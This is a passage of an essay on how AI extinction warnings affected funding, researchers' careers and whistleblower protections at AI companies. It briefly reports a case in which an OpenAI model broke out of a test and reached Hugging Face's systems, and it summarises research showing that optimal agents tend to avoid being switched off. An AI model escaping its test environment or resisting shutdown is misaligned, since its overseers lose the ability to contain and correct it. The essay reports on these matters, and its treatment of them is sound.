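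The warnings may have increased funding for AI. Crawford complained in 2016 that they attracted millions of dollars for conferences and research. Far more money later went into building AI, and people who feared catastrophe helped start two of the companies that received it.

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory, with Altman and Musk as its chairmen and pledges of $1 billion. Its founders said they wanted advanced AI to benefit everyone, and that it could do great damage if people built or used it badly. Musk, who had compared AI to summoning a demon 14 months earlier, helped pay for the laboratory in the hope that careful people would build advanced AI first.

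Anthropic has an even clearer connection with the early warnings. In 2015 Dario Amodei worked at Baidu, where Ng led research, and also advised Open Philanthropy on the risks of AI. He suggested that one of the most serious and least studied risks was that governments would use AI as a weapon or fear that a rival was about to, which could upset nuclear deterrence. He later helped write "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", became head of research at OpenAI, and left to found Anthropic with several colleagues in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, who had helped pay for the Puerto Rico conference, led the company's first large investment round, of $124 million. Sam Bankman-Fried, who was also giving money to reduce existential risk, led the second, of $580 million.

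These early backers invested partly because they thought AI was dangerous. Later investors mostly wanted a return. According to Stanford HAI, OpenAI raised $40 billion and Anthropic raised $13 billion in single rounds in 2025. Together, the two rounds equalled about 15 percent of that year's private investment in AI. There is no good evidence that fear of extinction motivated much of this investment. AI ethics researchers would say that the warnings worked as advertising, but the products were also earning revenue at a record pace. If neither company had existed, some of the same investors would probably have backed their rivals.

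The warnings therefore probably influenced who founded the companies and who funded their first few years, but had much less effect on total funding. People who think companies are building AI too fast may count even that influence as a cost, though it is the opposite of the cost Atkinson predicted.

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the company offered about $81 billion of stock, the largest initial public offering on record, and that the first day of trading valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion. The offering was about four times what private investors had put into AI companies worldwide in 2015. Amodei, the company's chief executive, had signed the statement on extinction in May 2023.

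## What happened to Russell, Hinton and Bengio

Amodei built a company partly on his concern about AI, but many of the researchers who warned of its risks stayed in universities, where a career depends on colleagues' good opinion. Russell, Hinton and Bengio are the most senior of those who warned. Journalists have interviewed all three many times, so it is easier to trace how they were treated than how almost anyone else was.

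### Russell's career since 2013

Russell had taught at Berkeley since 1986, so speaking about the dangers of AI put his reputation at risk but hardly his job. Henshall, who profiled him for TIME, traces his campaign for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons to a 2013 email from Human Rights Watch. By 2015 he was also one of Bostrom's most vocal supporters within AI, according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015).

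The same article quotes two eminent sceptics, neither of whom was talking about Russell in particular. Edward Feigenbaum, an emeritus professor at Stanford, said it was "ridiculous to talk about such things so early" because AI was "eons away". Etzioni spoke of a "Frankenstein complex", which is more personal than Feigenbaum's objection about timing because it implies that something is wrong with the people who worry. But Etzioni also told the magazine he couldn't rule out that the sceptics were mistaken.

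Russell founded his research centre at Berkeley in 2016, with much of its funding from a donor outside the field. In 2021 he gave the BBC's Reith Lectures, a prestigious annual series, on living with AI, and Britain made him an Officer of the Order of the British Empire. The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence gave him its Award for Research Excellence in 2022. He testified to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023, alongside Bengio and Amodei, and has co-chaired an OECD expert group on the future of AI.

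The 2022 award is the best evidence of what other AI researchers thought of Russell, because they choose the winner. But it honours a whole career, and he had done much of his best-known research before 2013. By contrast, he was invited to give the lectures and speak at the Senate hearing largely because of his warnings.

Russell also included his concern in the fourth edition of the standard AI textbook, which he and Peter Norvig published in 2020. This edition drops the assumption that a machine has a fixed goal and knows exactly what that goal is. Henshall, citing the book's website, reports that 1,547 colleges and universities use it. Lecturers who found the change embarrassing were free to teach from another book.

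Russell's sharpest public exchange with a colleague was probably with LeCun in 2019, and he was as rude as LeCun. By 2023 he had become more pessimistic about whether researchers would learn to make advanced AI safe before somebody built it, though he was more hopeful about governments. In *Human Compatible* he had imagined humanity answering an alien civilisation's warning with an out-of-office message. After the pause letter, he told Henshall that "humanity returned to the office".

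### Hinton's conversation with Bostrom

Krueger remembers Hinton playing down the danger in the mid-2010s, but Hinton was gloomier in at least one conversation. In 2015 he gave the keynote at a meeting on machine learning at the Royal Society in London, where Bostrom also spoke. A reporter from The New Yorker found the two talking in a crowd of researchers. Hinton didn't expect human-level AI before 2070, and said he was "in the camp that is hopeless". He thought political systems would use it to terrorise people.

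Bostrom asked Hinton why, in that case, he was doing the research. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, "but the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet". He was echoing Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb and said that scientists who see something "technically sweet" go ahead and do it. The reporter asked whether people could control such a machine. Hinton replied that less intelligent things did not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones.

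One of the most respected people in deep learning told a journalist, in front of colleagues, that AI might be impossible to control and that he was building it anyway. This seems to have done him no harm, so the subject can't have been completely off limits for someone of his standing. However, he wasn't asking anyone to change their work or give up money, so his colleagues had little reason to mind.

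New Statesman (2023) asked Hinton why the prospect of machines matching the brain by 2070 hadn't alarmed him at the time. He said that people care much more about what will happen in their children's lifetimes, and didn't mention fear of his colleagues.

### Leaving Google

Hinton changed his mind in early 2023 while trying to design analog computers that could run a language model on about 30 watts, roughly what a brain uses. He concluded that digital machines had an advantage no brain could match, because thousands of identical copies of a program can each train on different data and then pool what they learn, whereas people have to pass on knowledge slowly, in sentences. In February he emailed Roger Grosse, a colleague at the University of Toronto, that he thought there was a good chance of humanity ending within 20 years. Hinton credits Grosse, who was also worried, with encouraging him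 to go public.

On 1 May 2023, The New York Times broke the news of Hinton's departure from Google. Hinton told the paper that Google had been a "proper steward" of the technology (Prakash, 2023, *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*). The same day, he tweeted that he wanted to talk about the dangers "without considering how this impacts Google", correcting any impression that he had left to attack the company. WHDH, a Boston television station, quoted the tweet from a CNN report.

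Hinton later gave retirement as one of several reasons for leaving. In Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)* (2024), he said that he was 75 and thought it was time to retire. He told Zhao (2025) that he had always planned to retire at that age, and that he had timed his exit so that he could speak freely to the Times.

These accounts are compatible, but together they make Hinton's departure from Google weaker evidence of a social cost than it first appeared. He was not sacrificing a career. He expected his job to limit what he could say, but the reason he gave was the effect on Google, not ridicule or punishment.

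When Hinton left Google, Jeff Dean praised his "foundational breakthroughs" and thanked him for a decade of work. Dean had defended Google's treatment of Gebru in 2020, but it was easier for Google to be gracious this time because Hinton was leaving voluntarily and had just praised the company.

Some of the strongest criticism came from people who thought Hinton had spoken too late. Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had fired after Gebru, told the Associated Press she was upset that he hadn't spoken out during his decade of influence there. According to the AP's report in Fortune (2023), she called it "a privilege" to skip over discrimination and abuse that were already hurting people and worry about something further off. She was criticizing Hinton's conduct and priorities, not his competence, and his earlier silence had provoked her at least as much as his warning.

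Aidan Gomez, who had helped invent the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, told the Associated Press that fearmongering about AI was "detached from the reality" of what the systems could do, and that talk of chatbots getting hold of nuclear weapons was hurting practical policy work. He didn't direct this at Hinton, who had invested in Gomez's company, Cohere.

Hinton had been treated much worse over neural networks. When he said the networks needed more data and faster computers, people took it as "a lame excuse". According to New Statesman, in 1986 he handed a breakthrough paper to Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI, who left the room without reading it. Hinton doesn't describe any comparable treatment after he began warning about extinction. Someone with that history may also mind disapproval less than most people. In the 2024 interview, while discussing his unusual theory of the mind, he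 said he was always very happy to hold a belief that most people rejected.

### Bengio's change of mind

Bengio told an audience in 2017 to "set aside your fears" about AI. In Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*, an interview from autumn 2023, he recalled supervising Krueger, who was "very concerned about these questions", and said he hadn't paid too much attention himself. He said that among machine-learning researchers "it was not a subject". Bengio's account supports Krueger's memory of being almost alone, but he seems to describe indifference more than a taboo.

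A few months later he described his past a little differently, telling University Affairs in *‘We haven’t yet had an AI Hiroshima’* (2024) that early on "only a few nuts like me" had urged caution. He may have meant caution about misuse by companies and governments, which had concerned him for years, rather than about extinction. But the remark suggests that people's memories of their own positions can easily shift once caution has become respectable.

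Bengio changed his mind over the winter of 2022 to 2023 because of ChatGPT. He signed the pause letter in March, several weeks before Hinton's announcement, and told TIME that he and Hinton had reached very similar conclusions "without talking to each other". He compared the experience to believing you had acted well all your life and then hearing that you had been building a bomb that would kill everyone. The change was painful, but nobody else imposed it on him, so it doesn't count as a social cost. The press also exaggerated his distress. A BBC headline said he felt "lost" over his life's work, and New Statesman repeated the word, but Bengio denies saying it.

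Bengio's colleagues mainly objected that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, a familiar argument in AI ethics. According to Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *‘AI Godfather’ Yoshua Bengio* (2023), the reaction he met most often at Mila came from people working on discrimination and human rights. Other colleagues were uneasy because he couldn't quantify the danger as climate scientists can with their models. These were objections to his argument, and Bengio doesn't describe anyone shunning or insulting him.

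Bengio still thought most of the field was uncomfortable with the subject. When Obsolete asked him how opinion had changed, he laughed and said that perhaps 0.1 percent of machine-learning researchers used to pay attention to it and "maybe now it's 5%". Paying attention to a question is different from agreeing that it matters, but more than a third of the NLP researchers surveyed in 2022 had already said that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe. If Bengio meant his figure at all seriously, he was probably underestimating his colleagues.

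Bengio joined a United Nations scientific advisory board in 2023, and that November Britain chose him to lead an international report on the safety of advanced AI. TIME's July 2024 interview, *Yoshua Bengio*, reports that the project involved 75 experts, including a panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union and the UN. An interim report came out in May 2024, and the full International AI Safety Report followed in January 2025.

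Hinton, Russell and Arvind Narayanan served as senior advisers. Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, had co-written a critique of the extinction statement, so at least some people who disagreed with Bengio about extinction were willing to put their names on a document he was editing.

In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to design AI systems that are safe from the start. The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct* reports that it had $30 million, which he estimated would fund about 18 months of basic research. Some of the money came from FLI and Jaan Tallinn, who had backed the Puerto Rico conference ten years earlier. This funding shows that Bengio could count on donors who already shared his fears, but it is weaker evidence of what the rest of the field thought of him. He also stopped running Mila that year,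 but stayed on as an adviser and continued to do research, most of it now on safety.

### The quarrel with LeCun

The public split among the three Turing Award winners, Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, might have strained their personal relationships. LeCun had worked under Hinton as a young researcher in Toronto, and later worked with Bengio at Bell Laboratories. As recently as 2022, according to VentureBeat, Hinton and LeCun were both defending deep learning against critics who said it had "hit a wall".

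LeCun began answering Hinton on Twitter before Hinton left Google. On 2 April 2023 he disputed the risk itself, calling an AI takeover "very, very low-probability and preventable rather easily". On 28 May he criticized Hinton's record as a forecaster, writing that Hinton had been "totally wrong" about AI's effect on jobs. This criticism was partly fair, since Hinton said in 2024 that he had been mistaken to predict in 2016 that machines would read medical images much better than doctors by 2021.

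LeCun came closer to attacking Hinton's competence when he tweeted, after Hinton gave a talk in Cambridge that spring, that Hinton "only started thinking about these things a couple of months ago". A reader could take this to mean that a newcomer's opinion deserved little weight. But Hinton agreed that his alarm was recent, though his conversation with Bostrom shows that he had thought about the problem years before. On 6 June LeCun complained of a "destructive moral panic", without naming anyone.

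The argument grew more heated that autumn, when it turned to regulation, but LeCun didn't accuse Hinton or Bengio of lying. He was harshest about the heads of technology companies, who he said had "an unwarranted superiority complex", though he accepted that some of them were sincerely worried.

Bengio kept mostly to the argument. In a reply reported by Business Insider, he pointed out that LeCun also thought human-level AI could be a few years to a few decades away, and said there was too much uncertainty to ignore the stakes. Each side was suspicious of the other's motives, though. The host of a GZERO Media segment summarised Bengio as worrying that commercial incentives might lead executives such as LeCun to play down the risk.

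None of the three seems to have said publicly that a friendship or collaboration ended over AI risk. During the autumn dispute, Ng posted a photograph from a party for Hinton's retirement, and LeCun posted one of himself with Hinton and Bengio, saying that people can disagree about important things "but still be good friends". Bengio called the people on both sides "generally rational colleagues". They may have been less friendly in private, since all of them had reasons to look magnanimous. But if one had cut another off, a journalist would probably have heard about it.

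LeCun and Hinton were still disagreeing three years later. The title of a May 2026 episode of the podcast Unsupervised Learning, *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm*, ends with "Why Hinton is Wrong".

### Honours for both sides

Hinton and the physicist John Hopfield won the Nobel Prize in Physics in October 2024. *Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton is both AI pioneer and front man* (Confino, 2024) attributes Hinton's award to his work on neural networks. The committee singled out the Boltzmann machine, a type of network he helped invent in the 1980s. The prize shows that 17 months of warning about extinction had not made him too embarrassing to honour. It doesn't show that physicists agreed with the warnings, since he would presumably have deserved it just as much without them. He repeated the warnings in part of his speech at the Nobel banquet.

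LeCun is the natural comparison, because he had much the same achievements as Hinton and Bengio but took the other side.

| Researcher | Position on starting to warn, or in 2023 for LeCun | Main posts afterwards | Major honours afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell | Professor at Berkeley, about 51 | Head of a new research centre | Reith Lectures; Award for Research Excellence |
| Hinton | Researcher at Google, 75 | Retired from Google | Nobel Prize in Physics; Queen Elizabeth Prize |
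| Bengio | Professor in Montreal and head of Mila, 59 | Chair of the international report; founder of LawZero | Queen Elizabeth Prize |
| LeCun | Professor in New York and chief AI scientist at Meta, 62 | Founder of AMI Labs | Queen Elizabeth Prize |

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering with four other people in 2025. LeCun and Manyika list it alongside the Turing Award, which the three had won together before Hinton and Bengio fell out with LeCun over the danger of AI. If the judges had been penalising people for warning about that danger, they could have honoured LeCun and left out the other two.

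LeCun's career shows how easily a setback could be misread. In November 2025, *The rise of Yann LeCun* (Smith, 2025) reported that he was planning to leave Meta to launch a start-up. He had been saying for years that large language models would never lead to human-level intelligence, while Meta spent heavily on them. If he had been warning about extinction instead, many people would have taken his exit as proof that companies push out researchers who warn about it.

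He presents himself as a dissenter too. At VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, he said that people who expect language models to become superintelligent are "hypnotized", and that the big laboratories are too busy chasing the same results to try something different. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, the audience gave him a hero's welcome. Famous researchers on either side of the extinction debate could evidently hold an unpopular opinion and still get a friendly reception.

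There is little evidence that Russell, Hinton and Bengio suffered socially for their warnings. Russell knew that some colleagues considered the subject "less than serious" and spoke anyway, while Hinton and Bengio have mostly explained their earlier silence by saying that the danger seemed far away. Some people scorned their views, mostly mildly, and occasionally questioned their judgement. Lasting damage to their jobs, funding or standing is hard to find. Bengio gave up a great deal of time to committees and interviews by choice.

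### Why their careers say little about other people's

All three had tenure or were close to retirement when they gave their strongest warnings. Hinton and Bengio had also won the Turing Award, and by 2023 the subject was far more respectable than it had been when Krueger joined Bengio's laboratory. Their experience doesn't show what would have happened to an unknown researcher who said the same things in 2014.

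Another problem is survivorship bias, the error of judging a risk only by the people who survived it. Suppose 100 researchers were worried in 2014, 10 of them eminent and 90 junior. All 10 eminent researchers spoke out and came to no harm. Of the junior researchers, 80 kept quiet and 10 spoke out, and five of those 10 lost their funding and left the field.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a journalist looks back after ten years for researchers who warned early and finds 15, all with healthy careers. The journalist concludes that speaking out was safe, even though half of the junior researchers who spoke out had to leave. The count leaves out those who left and the 80 who kept quiet, some of whom may have judged their chances correctly. The true number who left might be zero, but the 15 careers would look the same either way.

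The bias can also work the other way. Researchers who met contempt when they spoke out are more likely to write about it than those who met only polite indifference. Someone who collected only published complaints would overestimate the danger of speaking out as badly as the journalist underestimated it.

Bengio believes the silent group existed. He told University Affairs that many people had been worried about the risks but "didn't speak up for fear of being judged". As the former head of a large institute, he was well placed to hear such things in private, particularly after he changed sides, which gave worried colleagues a reason to confide in him. But he gave no names or numbers, and he didn't say whether those people were students or professors.

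## Junior researchers and company employees

Students and new staff had the most to fear, though Bengio didn't say who the frightened people were. Doctoral students need a supervisor's reference to get a first job, and assistant professors need senior colleagues' votes to get tenure. Companies can dismiss their researchers, many of whom receive much of their pay in shares.

### Steinhardt and Krueger

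Jacob Steinhardt began writing about AI safety as a doctoral student at Stanford. In June 2015 he published an essay on his blog about the short-term and long-term challenges of making AI safe, and a year later he co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" with five others. In 2019 the University of California, Berkeley, made him an assistant professor of statistics. His interest in safety evidently didn't deter the department, though it had other reasons to hire him, since he had also worked on more conventional problems, such as protecting learning systems from corrupted training data.

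Krueger was much blunter, telling the Canadian committee that he had talked about extinction "every chance I get" for over a decade. Cambridge hired him anyway and let him build a group around the subject. In *David Krueger on AI alignment in academia and coordination*, he said he had looked for people who "understand and care about the problem", so worrying about the risk counted in a few students' favour. He says he also initiated the 2023 statement on extinction while still an assistant professor. In its profile *David Krueger*, CIFAR, the Canadian research organisation that appointed him to a chair in 2025, gives his field as reducing the risk of human extinction from AI. He now does this work at the university where he had kept quiet about it as a new master's student.

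These two careers show that a young academic could work openly on catastrophic risk and still get a good post, but not how many others were deterred. Both men became professors after 2016, when, according to Krueger, the open mockery had mostly stopped, so their appointments don't show what a hiring committee would have done in 2014.

### Publication and advice

By the end of the decade, leading conferences did accept students' papers on loss of control. In 2021 NeurIPS published "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power", whose lead author, Alex Turner, was a doctoral student at Oregon State University. The paper gives a mathematical version of the idea behind Russell's coffee robot. Suppose that switching a machine off leads to one final state, while leaving it on allows it to reach any of three others. If each of the four states is given a random value, the "off" state will be the best only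 one time in four, so for most goals the machine does better by staying on. Turner and his colleagues proved that this holds for a broad class of simple environments.

Reviewers could judge that theorem without an opinion about extinction, so its acceptance is better evidence that the field tolerated the mathematics than that it tolerated the warning. Nobody seems to have compared acceptance rates for safety papers with those for similar papers on other subjects, and reviewers' reasons for rejecting a paper usually stay private.

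There is even less evidence about the advice students received. Krueger remembers Bengio arguing with him, which is different from telling him to drop the subject for the sake of his career. Other supervisors may well have told students to wait until they had tenure, but such conversations rarely leave a record.

Counting worried professors would also be misleading, because companies and non-profits were hiring the same people. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had six authors, of whom only Steinhardt became a professor. The large AI laboratories paid far more and had better computers, so the others had little need of a university post. Their absence from universities isn't evidence that universities rejected them.

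### What employers can do

A colleague who disapproves of someone's views can laugh at them, avoid working with them or write a lukewarm reference, but an employer can take away their income. CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit* (2026), a guide for California lawyers, lists firing, demotion, cuts to pay or hours, harassment and reassignment to undesirable work as forms of retaliation. Most of these are formal penalties that someone with authority has to decide on, usually in writing and on a particular date. Historians can therefore confirm them much more easily than they can confirm that colleagues were unfriendly, although people tend to dispute the reason for the penalty.

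### Aschenbrenner's dismissal

In April 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on a team trying to keep future AI systems safe. Woo and Palazzolo of The Information broke the news, citing a person with knowledge of the situation who said the company had dismissed Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. The reporters couldn't establish what the two men had allegedly leaked. They noted that Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had taken part in the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman the previous November.

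Aschenbrenner gave his own account in a podcast interview that June, which Transformer summarised in *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. He said he had written an internal memo criticising OpenAI's security and taken his concerns to the board, after which the personnel department gave him a formal warning. When the company later fired him, he said, it told him that the memo was the reason he was being fired rather than warned again. He also said he had been questioned about his team's "loyalty to the company".

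He acknowledged sending three outside researchers a document for comment, which set out ideas about the safety and security measures that human-level AI would require. "That's the leak," he said, in a passage that NDTV quotes. OpenAI alleged that the document contained sensitive information, which he denied. *OpenAI #8*, a commentary published soon after the interview, argued that if his account was true, the company had punished a whistleblower and admitted it to him. In July an OpenAI spokeswoman told The New York Times that the concerns he had raised had not led to his departure.

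Both sides agree that he shared a document outside the company, but they disagree about whether OpenAI would have fired him for that alone. He shared it about six months before he lost his job, which gives some support to his version, although a company may take months to discover a leak. His closeness to Sutskever is a third possible reason, and all three may have contributed. None of them is a public warning about extinction. Even by his own account, he got into trouble for telling the board that the company was failing to protect its secrets.

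Losing the job did him little lasting harm. Two months later he published a long essay predicting very rapid progress in AI, and it went viral. Fortune (2025) reported that he had since turned its argument into a hedge fund's investment strategy, and that the fund by then managed about $1.5 billion.

### Kokotajlo and the exit agreement

Daniel Kokotajlo, another OpenAI researcher, resigned that spring. He told Vox that he had gradually lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle human-level AI responsibly. He refused to sign an agreement never to criticise the company when he left. This put nearly $2 million of his shares at risk, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*.

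These were vested shares, which he had already earned by working at OpenAI for long enough. Vox explained that employees often received most of their expected pay in this form and thought of vested shares as their own. But the company's exit papers required departing employees to sign a release within 60 days to keep them. An accompanying agreement barred them from criticising OpenAI for life. Vox's reporter Kelsey Piper wrote, in a passage the programmer Simon Willison copied to his blog, that people who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose everything they had vested.

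They couldn't reveal that the agreement existed, either. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* quotes a clause requiring them to keep the agreement's terms confidential "now and forever". The post at first described another clause as forbidding anything that might harm OpenAI's business, until Jacob Hilton, a former employee, argued that it was only meant to stop people from stealing business relationships.

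Because the non-disparagement agreements were secret, outsiders could not tell why former employees stayed silent. Someone who left OpenAI and never criticised it might have been satisfied with its work on safety, or might have signed one. People whose silence a company has bought may neither fear ridicule nor doubt the danger, and no survey of researchers' opinions would have detected that the silence was bought.

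Piper published her first article on 17 May 2024, and Altman apologised the next day. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces his post, where he wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and never would. He called the provision one of the few things that had "genuinely embarrassed" him at OpenAI, and said he hadn't known about it. Vox then obtained company documents with similar provisions, and Altman had signed some of these documents. He may have signed them without reading every clause, but his signature makes his explanation harder to accept.

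Within days OpenAI promised not to cancel vested shares under any circumstances. It also released former employees from agreements that bound them but not the company. *OpenAI Fallout* cites Bloomberg's confirmation of the change, but points out that outsiders couldn't be sure everyone had been told, because anybody still under an agreement wasn't free to say so. That summer two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan (2024), raised the clauses in a letter to Altman.

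Anthropic acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements, like OpenAI's, had prohibited criticism of the company, and said it would not enforce those terms against people who raised safety concerns. Nobody has reported that Anthropic threatened to take back vested shares.

Kokotajlo apparently didn't lose his money, and if Altman is right, neither did anyone else. The agreement is still excellent evidence that OpenAI's employees expected speaking out to cost them money, because it put their employer's threat in writing. Krueger's testimony that researchers feared for their careers is weaker evidence because it depends on memory.

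### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). They asked the companies not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding money people have earned. They also asked for an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and for employees to be allowed to criticise openly as long as they protect trade secrets. Finally, they asked the companies not to retaliate against people who make confidential information about risks public after other channels have failed.

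Bengio, Hinton and Russell endorsed the letter. None of them worked for an AI company by then, since Hinton had left Google. Current employees of AI companies signed more cautiously.

| Signatories | Signed by name | Signed anonymously |
|---|---|---|
| Current OpenAI employees | 0 | 4 |
| Former OpenAI employees | 5 | 2 |
| Current Google DeepMind employees | 1 | 0 |
| Former Google DeepMind employees | 1 | 0 |

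All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, the only current employee to sign by name, was signing a letter mostly about another company. Thirteen signatories are too few to support statistical conclusions, and some may have withheld their names more to avoid reporters than to avoid their managers. But the signatures are evidence of how employees acted at the time rather than a later recollection, and they are consistent with the letter's complaint that confidentiality agreements stopped employees from voicing their concerns. OpenAI told reporters it agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial" (Stars and Stripes, 2024).

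The signatories also complained that whistleblower laws were little use to them. Those laws mostly protect people who report crimes or other violations, and it wasn't illegal to build a system that might escape its makers' control.

### California's SB 53

California has partly filled this gap with SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing its predecessor (Mayer Brown, 2025). The law protects some employees of companies that develop the most powerful models from retaliation if they report that the company poses a "specific and substantial danger" to the public, even if it has broken no law.

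The danger must come from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Such a risk is difficult to prove in advance. The incident must also happen in one of a few ways, such as a model escaping control or giving expert help with a biological weapon. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that New York protects people who report a danger to even one person.

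California's AI law protects employees who report catastrophic dangers only if their job involves assessing, managing or addressing the most serious incidents, though it protects any employee who reports a violation of the law. It does not protect contractors, although companies often hire them to test models for dangerous abilities. An earlier draft included them, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments weakened the protections.

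SB 53 would have only partly helped Kokotajlo. Companies may no longer use a contract to stop employees from reporting catastrophic risks to the authorities, as Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains. But the law protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people within the company, not to newspapers, so it doesn't grant the letter's fourth request. It comes closer to granting the second, because large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it and brief the board every quarter.

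Aschenbrenner might have benefited more, since he went to the board. He would have had to show that he had reasonable cause to believe OpenAI's poor security created a danger on the scale the law requires. If he had then shown that his memo contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have had to prove that it would have fired him anyway. That rule matters in a case like his, where the company has an innocent explanation and the employee can't see its private deliberations. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, which is trivial for a large AI developer, but employees can also sue for damages.

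### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced a broader federal proposal, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, in the U.S. Senate on 15 May 2025. It would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, without California's threshold of 50 casualties. Employees who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor, and could go to federal court if the department didn't act. According to congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay, and employees could not sign these rights away.

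Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the need for federal protection with a recent case in which an OpenAI model broke out of a test and reached Hugging Face's systems. An employee who had foreseen this and told the government might have had no such protection. They also cite OpenAI's dismissal of a safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she had objected to a product launch. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies. Her objections concerned child safety rather than catastrophe, but as with Aschenbrenner, it is difficult for outsiders to establish the real reason for the dismissal.

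The bill was still in committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-October the House had passed its version, but only the Armed Services Committee had approved the Senate's, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). If Congress doesn't enact the protections before its term ends in January 2027, their supporters will have to reintroduce them.

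### Employers or colleagues

The best-documented material penalties of the period came from employers. OpenAI threatened its employees' savings in writing, and it dismissed Aschenbrenner, whatever its reason. Google had already forced out Gebru over a different kind of criticism. Krueger's complaints are mostly about colleagues, but the only post he gave up over his public outreach was with the British government. There is no equally well-documented case of an academic who lost a job, a grant or a promotion because colleagues disliked warnings about extinction.

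This comparison makes universities look better because a hiring committee never has to explain why it preferred another candidate. Colleagues could have done more total damage than employers did, through many small decisions that nobody recorded.

The companies also weren't punishing people for believing in catastrophic risk. Altman had signed the statement on extinction a year before Vox published OpenAI's exit agreement. Under that agreement, a former employee could have said that AI might kill everyone, but not that OpenAI was being reckless about it. This fits Krueger's description of a taboo less well than Whittaker's view that companies push out people who threaten their business.
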